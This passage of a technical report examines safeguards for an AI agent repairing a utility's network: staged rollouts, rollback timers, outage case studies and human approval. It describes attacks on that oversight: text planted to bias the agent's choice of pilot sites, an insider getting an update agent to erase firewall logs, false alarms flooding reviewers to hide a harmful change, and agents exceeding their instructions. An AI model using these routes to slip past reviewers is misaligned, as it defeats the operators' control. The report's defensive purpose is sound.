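Larger stages also stop more often for no good reason. If a site has a 1% chance of dropping out in any ten minutes whatever the operator does, a stage of eight sites has about an 8% chance of stopping needlessly in that time. Comparing the moved sites with those still on router A helps, since a storm would affect both groups.

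Staging helps less once service has already failed. If all 40 sites have lost contact, moving them can hardly make things worse, so the utility could reasonably move them all at once, provided it can easily reverse the move.

### Who picks the first sites

The formula holds only if the sites are chosen at random. An agent asked to pick a safe starting group might sensibly choose the sites with the fewest past faults and the best records. If these are all among the 28 with working standby links, even a first stage of 28 sites would not reveal the problem. An attacker could get the same result by planting text that recommends particular "pilot sites" or makes the sites without working standby links look unsuitable for a test. The program that draws the sites should therefore run outside the agent, and only after the agent has submitted its final change, so that nobody can tailor the change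 to the chosen sites.

A random draw can still miss a whole type of equipment. The operator can reduce this risk by grouping the sites by router model and line supplier, then drawing at least one site from each group. If the 12 dead links were all of one supplier's links, any site drawn from that supplier's group would reveal the fault.

The operator may also reasonably want to keep the site that supplies a hospital out of the first stage. But if that site has unusual equipment, success elsewhere is weak evidence that the change will work there.

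### Google Cloud: data that skipped the stages

Staging also fails if the harmful part of a change doesn't go through the stages. This caused a worldwide outage at Google Cloud on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's incident report.

The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within the customer's limits. On 29 May Google added new code to it, one region at a time. The rollout went smoothly because the faulty code ran only on a certain kind of policy data, and there was none yet. Two weeks later, a policy change with blank fields entered the database. The system copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing repeatedly in every region.

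Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes, they had turned off the new code everywhere, using a switch they had built into it. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on, and one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, ranks data changes as scarier than configuration changes, and both as scarier than code changes. He also asks whether the policy change in the incident was the first since Google added the feature, which Google doesn't say in its report. If it was, the two weeks of healthy operation before it were no evidence that the new code worked.

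A repair agent could change every site at once without sending any router commands. If all 40 site routers copy their list of permitted addresses from one central file, the agent only has to edit a line in that file. The operator should list the files and databases that many devices read, and roll out updates to them in stages too. Google has promised to do this for its own globally copied data.

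The outage also took down Google's status page, and the company needed about an hour to post its first notice. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. A rollout program should therefore treat a missing reading as a sign of failure, or it may continue because it received no alarm.

### Harms that staging can't reveal

Health tests, like reachability tests, miss changes that make a service less secure without interrupting it. A site that has switched to an unencrypted connection still answers normally, so a staged rollout would carry that weakness to all 40 sites with a healthy result at every stage. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. The devices would pass any ordinary health test, but the logs that investigators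 need would be gone. To catch such changes, the operator has to compare settings and records with what they should be, as the independent check does before the change runs.

Other faults appear only under heavy load. In the earlier example, router B's line could carry all 40 sites on a normal day but not during a storm. The operator would see no problem after moving only the first eight sites during a storm, or all 40 on a calm day. A small stage can't test the total load, so the operator has to calculate it. Similarly, the overload during Google's recovery appeared only in the larger regions.

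Some faults take longer to appear than the operator waits. One such fault caused the Azure Front Door outage of 29 October 2025. A faulty configuration loaded correctly and passed the health checks at every stage, but a delayed clean-up task then triggered a bug that crashed servers worldwide. Microsoft has since made its servers finish all such processing before they report success, so a fault of this kind should show up within 10 seconds. According to Microsoft, each server also has a separate process that tries every new configuration before the live software receives it. An operator that buys its routers may not be able to change them this way. If it can't, it has to wait longer than their slowest relevant task. For example, a router that renews its security certificate once a day can run normally for 23 hours after a change that breaks renewal.

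Some actions can't be done in stages or can't be undone. Deleting the only copy of a database happens in one step and leaves nothing to restore. Operating a breaker cuts or restores power at once. An operator could start with one breaker out of ten, but if closing it sends current into a line that someone is repairing, reopening it doesn't undo the injury. These actions need a person's approval and, on physical equipment, safeguards at the site. The operator can make some deletions reversible for 30 days by having the agent disable the item and a separate program delete it after that.

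### Rogers: a lowered risk rating and no way back in

Rogers, a Canadian telecom company, lost its mobile and fixed-line networks nationwide on 8 July 2022. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the CRTC, Canada's telecom regulator, traces the outage to the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. While tidying up the configuration of some routers, staff deleted a filter that limited which routes those routers passed on. Routes then flooded the core routers, which had no limit on how many they would accept. The core began to fail within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many couldn't call 911. Rogers took about 26 hours to restore everything.

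Rogers first rated the upgrade as high-risk, but its risk algorithm factored in earlier successes and had downgraded the upgrade to low-risk by the sixth phase. As a result, staff didn't have to test the change in a laboratory, get senior approval or give it extra scrutiny.

The five successful phases were weak evidence that deleting a filter was safe, because the phases contained different changes. They would have been good evidence if each had applied the same change to more routers. Likewise, an agent's record of moving 50 sites without trouble supports letting it move another, but not letting it edit a filter.

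Starting with a single router might not have prevented the outage either. Routers pass routes to each other, so one faulty router can overload others that nobody has changed. A small first stage limits the damage only if the failure stays on the devices in that stage.

Rogers then struggled to reverse the change. Engineers normally reached the routers through a management network, but it depended on the core that had just failed. They couldn't read the failed routers' error logs at first, and the company had to send people to the sites. Many staff also relied on Rogers phones. About five hours into the outage, the company was sending SIM cards from other carriers to its remote sites so that people there could talk to each other.

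Staff had also made several changes the same night and suspected two of them. They took about 14 hours to find the cause. An operator can avoid much of this confusion by making one change at a time, including changes by an agent, and recording exactly when each begins.

Rogers has since built a separate management network, added backup connections from other carriers and limited how many routes its core routers accept. The regulator's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (CRTC, 2024) says these measures addressed the cause of the outage and that Rogers has confirmed carrying out the reviewers' further recommendations.

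The example utility could give each site router a mobile modem for emergency access, using a carrier that doesn't supply the site's main links. Twice a year, engineers could disconnect both main links at a site and check that they can still log in through the modem. The agent should have no access to these modems, so that one bad change can't cut off both normal and emergency access.

### Timers that undo a change

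A router can also reverse a change without hearing from anyone. Many routers can apply a new configuration provisionally and restore the old one unless somebody confirms the change in time. To move site 23, the utility would use this feature as follows:

1. The site's router saves its current settings.
2. It switches to the link to router B and starts a ten-minute timer.
3. A program at the control centre tests the site over the new link. If the site is healthy, the program sends a confirmation and the router keeps the change.
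4. If no confirmation arrives within ten minutes, the router goes back to router A.

The contract described earlier lets the agent move one site and move it back if the control centre loses contact. If the standby link is dead, the command to move back can't reach the site, but a timer can return it after ten minutes. With the timer, even if the utility moved all 40 sites at once, the 12 bad moves would cause 2 site-hours of lost contact, compared with 126 if crews had to visit.

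The confirmation has to depend on the health test. If the agent's script sends the confirmation as soon as the router accepts the command, the timer protects only against a complete loss of contact. The old settings must also still work when the timer runs out, and they won't if router A has failed by then.

Rogers had not set up this kind of automatic rollback, and Xona Partners found it unclear whether rollback would have helped on the routers where staff deleted the filter. Restoring the filter should have stopped the flood but might not have brought back core routers that had already crashed.

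### A corrupted saved state

Rollback depends on having a good state to return to. Azure Front Door updates its "last known good" configuration whenever a rollout finishes successfully. On 29 October 2025, a faulty configuration passed every stage before the crashes began, so the system saved it as the last known good one. To restart the crashed software, each server had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about four and a half hours.

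Engineers can now return to any earlier version with one click. Microsoft has also moved some of its critical services onto separate servers that run a day-old configuration, so a fault that shows up within a day shouldn't reach them.

The example utility could keep dated copies of each router's settings for the past month on a machine where the agent and the routers can add copies but not change or delete them. It should mark a copy as good only after the network has run on it for a week, and it should regularly restore one to a spare router. An old copy may lack later changes that the site still needs, such as a new firewall rule, so for a recent mistake, undoing that one change is usually safer than restoring everything.

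Emergency work can bypass all of these protections. In the other Azure Front Door outage, on 9 October, the rollout system had correctly blocked faulty data. Engineers then cleaned up the data by hand, which bypassed the safeguards and let it spread. At its worst, the outage affected about 6% of the service in Europe and 16% in Africa. Microsoft now sends clean-up work through the same stages as any other change. Rogers' outage also began with clean-up work, so an operator shouldn't let an agent skip the stages because it has labelled a change as clean-up.

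### Recovering without a second outage

Bilal and colleagues found no study that independently tested whether an agent's changes could be rolled back, so the best evidence comes from companies' accounts of conventional systems. Rollback often works. In February 2026, a configuration change disrupted a safety filter that supports Google's Gemini models. Google Cloud (2026) reports that engineers got an alert 17 minutes after the trouble began, restored the previous configuration and added capacity. Customers still had errors for almost two hours.

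Bringing everything back at once can cause a new overload. When Rogers restored its network, it limited how fast phones could reconnect, as it had learned to do from an outage the year before. In October 2026, after one of its UK data centres lost power, Google waited for most of the storage to recover and then let traffic return gradually. The example utility may also need to reconnect its sites gradually. If 40 sites reconnect together and each sends its stored readings at 10 megabits per second, they will need 400 megabits per second on a line that carries 200.

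Automation that keeps making repairs during a recovery can prolong the outage. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an October 2025 outage that began when an automatic program, running late, replaced the current list of addresses for a database service with an old one. The program had checked that its list was newer before it started, but didn't check again before applying it. A second program then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the service with no addresses. The automation couldn't fix this, so engineers had to do it by hand.

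Later that morning, another AWS system was testing servers before their network settings had fully arrived. Healthy servers alternately failed and passed the test, so the system kept removing them and putting them back. The strain eventually triggered an automatic failover, which took more working capacity out of service. Engineers ended the connection errors by switching off automatic failover. AWS said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer, a device that spreads traffic across servers, can remove in this way.

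A repair agent could do something similar. When sites return to router A after a rollback, their error counts may jump for a few minutes, and the agent could mistake this for a new fault and move them back to router B. A rollback should therefore automatically suspend the agent's permission to make changes until an engineer restores it, though the agent can keep reading data and suggesting causes. After their outages, Google, Microsoft and AWS halted changes or switched off the automation involved while they made it safer.

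The operator also needs a limit on the rate of changes that applies before anyone has noticed a problem. The contract for the example network already stops the agent after it moves three sites in a day. The executor should enforce that limit and also refuse to move the same site more than twice without an engineer's approval. The three-site limit will sometimes delay a good repair, but a wrong diagnosis, or an attacker who has fooled every earlier check, can then cut off at most three sites before a person has to look.

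## Human approval

In the example network, the agent has to stop and call an engineer after moving three sites in a day. The protection this gives depends on what the engineer knows that the agent doesn't, and on how carefully the engineer reads the agent's request.

### What approval can add

An engineer may know things that are missing from the data, such as planned maintenance, exceptions for particular customers and the organisation's tolerance for risk (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026). In the example network, the engineer might remember that a crew is working on 12 of the standby links, even though nobody has updated the inventory. The source, *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop*, is a working draft on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards but has not endorsed the draft.

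Approval also makes someone responsible for the change. Under the draft, the system records the time, the agent, the engineer's decision and the command that finally ran, so investigators know whom to ask. But an engineer who had only ten seconds and a one-line summary to decide with can't really be responsible for it.

Finally, approval delays the repair. While the engineer reads, a brief fault, such as the jump in errors after a rollback, may clear up, or a new reading may contradict the diagnosis.

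### How often reviewers miss a dangerous action

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. Both make people approve requests they should reject.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest recent test of people approving an agent's actions. In the test, 1,053 paid testers did programming work with Anthropic's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check by a language model blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain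 why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also weren't protecting their own systems.

Anthropic also reports that its users approve 97% of permission requests. This proves little by itself, since most requests are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. They may think harder about a plan than about a single command, or have more preferences about plans.

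Defects can be harder for a reviewer to spot when the code has passed automatic checks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect but passed the available checks, which the participants knew covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily spotted faulty code when a check failed. A network engineer is in a similar position when reading that a verifier has passed a change.

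Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from bad recommendations. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised. Fewer than one in ten noticed anything wrong after a general warning at the start, and about a quarter did when an alert interrupted their work. Technical professionals did no better than the others. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

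Other studies found a weaker effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists showed automation bias in about 7% of cases, and time pressure didn't make it more frequent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found people at the US Military Academy less prone to automation bias than the general public. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), much of the evidence for it comes from online workers with no stake in the task, and the effect is much weaker when experts do their own jobs. An engineer protecting a network they know would therefore probably do better than Anthropic's testers.

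But that engineer may also be overloaded. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, reports that security analysts who face constant low-value alerts suppress them in bulk and skim the rest by severity. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar permission requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

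None of these experiments tested engineers approving repairs to a network, so an operator has to test its own reviewers. Much as Anthropic did, it can occasionally insert harmful requests that the executor will refuse to carry out, and count how many the engineers reject. The engineers should know that these tests happen, but not when.

### Which changes need approval, and from whom

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to sort an agent's actions. A program first blocks anything forbidden, then allows low-risk actions, and sends whatever is left to a person. The sorting depends on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. For the example network, the result might look like this:

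| Change | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Switch off logging, edit the rules, or send a command to a pump | Nobody, because the program blocks it |
| Move one site to a tested standby link, up to three a day | Engineers, in advance |
| Move more sites, or change a firewall rule | The engineer on duty |
| Replace a core router's software, or edit a file that every router copies | The engineer on duty and a second engineer |

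If a change could affect the pumps, one of the approvers should be someone who runs them.

Cui and colleagues don't specify when a change should need a second approval. A second approver helps only if they check something the first didn't. Three Nokia engineers reviewed the procedure before the Optus outage, and none noticed the missing step. The utility could have its second engineer compare the sites in the request with the maintenance calendar before hearing the first engineer's opinion.

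Automatic checks should run before a request reaches an engineer, so that engineers don't spend time on changes a program would have rejected. The IETF draft requires a program to check the format of each configuration before it enters the approval queue, and an operator can run the whole independent check at that point too.

### What the reviewer should see

Bilal and colleagues propose that the engineer review a fixed bundle of information instead of a chat transcript. They write it as:

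R = (Δ, Pre, Checks, Canary, Rollback, Ptrs(E))

- **Δ:** the exact change
- **Pre:** the preconditions, which must hold before the change runs
- **Checks:** the tests the change has to pass, which the reviewer should see with their results
- **Canary:** the staged rollout plan
- **Rollback:** what triggers a rollback, and the steps for carrying it out
- **Ptrs(E):** links to the raw evidence, meaning the agent's queries and what they returned

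Cui and colleagues would also show the engineer the main reasons for the change, any gaps in the data, and what is likely to happen if nobody acts. The engineer can approve, reject, modify or defer the request. The data format at the end of the draft leaves out "defer", so anyone who builds from it would have to add that option. Cui and colleagues include a confidence score from 0 to 100 but warn that such scores aren't enough. An agent that has accepted a false inventory may be very confident.

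Here is a bad request for the example network:

```
Router A is failing because of a fault in release 7.2, installed on 3 March.
Moving all sites to router B will restore normal service.
Confidence: 96%. All checks passed.
Approve / Reject
```

The release number and date may be correct and still not show that the software caused the errors. The request also doesn't mention that the checks relied on the inventory, or how anyone would undo the move. A better request might read:

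```
CHANGE        Move 28 sites from router A to router B (exact commands linked)
EFFECT        The 28 sites will have no healthy fallback until router A is repaired
LEFT OUT      12 sites whose standby links failed a test at 09:02
BEFORE START  Each standby link must pass another test just before its site moves
CHECKS        Reachability, isolation, loops: passed, using the 09:02 link tests
              Load on router B's line: 112 of 200 Mb/s now, but 224 in a storm
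ROLLOUT       2 sites chosen at random, then 6, then 20, ten minutes apart
UNDO          A site returns to router A after 10 minutes unless it passes a health test
              Stop if any moved site misses a reading or loses 1% of its packets
IF NO CHANGE  Sites are losing 4% of packets, up from 1% an hour ago
NOT KNOWN     The cause. Router B runs the same release without errors
EVIDENCE      Raw error counts, link tests, maintenance calendar (linked)
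ANSWER        Approve / Reject / Modify / Defer
```

This gives the engineer a decision that needs their judgement. If they expect a storm that evening, they can move only 22 sites, which would need just 176 megabits per second even if traffic doubled.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that supports giving reviewers this kind of detail. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's office tasks, such as sending a file to an auditor. Half the requests broke a limit the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

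| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating their combined effect may have helped too, but the data are also consistent with no benefit. Even with the best display, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. Real reviewers might do worse, because harmful requests are much rarer in practice and people may not be looking for them.

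Software should fill in the approval request from recorded facts, so that a persuasive but wrong explanation from the agent doesn't frame the decision. Hossain and colleagues took the facts for their display from a separate recorder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its automated check doesn't read the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. The check did worse when Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and the data returned by the agent's tools. A human reviewer needs some explanation, but can read the change and the evidence first.

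A clearer display can also create false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a redesigned record of an agent's work made users more confident, especially when they were wrong. Rows of green check marks may have contributed, according to the paper. Listing what is still unknown may help counter this.

Rejecting a request should take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. If engineers have to write a paragraph to reject a change but can approve it with one click, some will approve it to save time.

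### Worked example: 60 requests a shift

If the agent sends 60 requests during an eight-hour shift and the engineer spends five minutes on each, the reviews take five hours, which leaves three hours for the engineer's other work.

Five minutes may also be too short. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. These times include writing and fixing code, so they don't show how long a network review should take. But if each request did need 10.8 minutes, 60 of them would take almost 11 hours, longer than the shift.

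The operator should therefore start from the time its staff have for reviews. If the engineer can spare 90 minutes a shift, they can review 18 requests at five minutes each, or eight at 10.8 minutes. The operator can reduce the number of requests by approving small reversible changes in advance and by combining related changes, so that moving 28 sites takes one request instead of 28. If there are still too many requests, the operator needs more reviewers or an agent that proposes fewer kinds of change.

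People who are asked to approve too many actions may find ways to avoid reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do.

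Requests also come in bursts. If a storm produces 20 in an hour, one engineer needs 100 minutes to review them, so a program should put the most urgent first. An attacker could create a similar burst by setting off many false alarms, then hide a harmful change among the requests. Cui and colleagues recommend limiting how often incoming telemetry can trigger the agent, because a flood of triggers could delay the response to a real incident.

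### Worked example: a verifier and a reviewer

Suppose a verifier misses 10% of harmful changes and a reviewer misses 20%. Of 100 harmful changes, the verifier lets 10 through. If the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the verifier's, the reviewer misses two of those 10, so 2% of harmful changes get past both.

The result is worse if both rely on the same false data.

| Cause of the verifier's 10 misses | Harmful changes that pass both |
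|---|---|
| Nothing that also misleads the reviewer | 2 in 100 |
| False data that also misleads the reviewer, in half the cases | 6 in 100 |
| False data that also misleads the reviewer, in every case | 10 in 100 |

The total can't exceed 10, because the verifier stops the other 90. But in the last case, the reviewer adds only delay. This could happen with the plan to move all 40 sites if the engineer checks it against the same false inventory that the verifier used. A second reviewer using that inventory would approve it too.

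The reviewer should therefore check decisive facts against a source the verifier didn't use, such as the maintenance calendar or a phone call to the crew. To learn how much its reviewers add, an operator should measure how many harmful changes they catch after the verifier has passed them. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed 61% of the defects that had passed the checks. At that rate, about six of the 100 harmful changes would get through even without shared false data.

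### When people are too slow

The government agencies want a person to approve any action that could do serious harm if wrong, and Cui and colleagues want the same for high-impact network changes. Advocates of closed loops answer that outages are expensive and that some faults spread faster than people can respond. Phillips (2026), in *From automated response to reasoning*, argues for systems that plan and act by themselves within set limits, and cites an average downtime cost of $15,000 a minute. However, that figure doesn't show how much downtime an agent would prevent.

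Some faults spread too fast for people to stop. Rogers' core network began to fail within two minutes of the faulty change, and Google's bad policy data reached every region within seconds. But an agent would probably have been too slow as well, because it needs several rounds of queries to reach a diagnosis. The fastest faults need simple protections that work without a diagnosis, such as Rogers' new limit on routes, and engineers can test these in advance. An agent's speed is more useful when a fault gets worse over several minutes or an hour.

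Cui and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which attackers flood a service with traffic. Conventional defences may adapt too slowly, so the agent drafts a filter to block the flood. An engineer has to approve the filter because it might also block real customers. Cui and colleagues don't specify how quickly the engineer must respond. An operator could let the filter start at once and expire after ten minutes unless an engineer confirms it.

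The agencies' position also has a weakness, because a tired reviewer may delay a repair without making it much safer. Anthropic's automated check did far better than its human testers, but the dangerous commands in that experiment were obvious. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. It also has no access to the data the agent has read, so it couldn't detect that the inventory and the link tests disagree. An operator can use a check like this before the engineer's review, but not as a substitute for it.

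For small, reversible changes, engineers can give their approval in advance, so that they decide once, with time to think, rather than during each incident. This fits the policy of Bilal and colleagues, who would limit closed loops to low-impact actions with strong verification. In the example network, suppose one site has lost contact and the engineer takes 15 minutes to approve its move to router B. The wait adds a quarter of a site-hour of lost service. With advance approval, the agent moves the site at once, and a timer reverses the move after ten minutes if it was a mistake. Even if the agent moves a healthy site, only a sixth of a site-hour is lost, so waiting isn't worthwhile.

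An approval given in advance has to settle whether the agent may act. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested standing rules with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. Some participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, while others approved every action separately. The rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of unwanted activity blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among people who used them. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came up while the assistant was working. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133 when asked.

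People can also approve too much in advance. Anthropic found that nearly half of the active users of its command-line coding tool had written rules that let some commands run without asking for approval, and many of those rules in effect allowed any command. A utility's standing approval should name one action from the fixed list, the sites it covers, the daily limit, the engineer responsible and an expiry date. If the action goes wrong, the utility should suspend the approval until someone has found out why.

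With working timers, the utility's engineers could also approve in advance moving all 40 sites at once if every site has lost contact. Moving them risks little at that point because they are already cut off. The approval would cover only this emergency, and a program outside the agent would have to confirm the loss of contact. An attacker who faked the loss could trigger the move, but the 12 sites with dead links would be cut off for only about ten minutes.

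Replacing the software on router A should require an engineer's approval, because undoing it could take hours. To shorten the wait, the agent can prepare the change, run the checks and call the engineer while it fills in the request. If nobody answers, the request should expire and the software should stay as it is.
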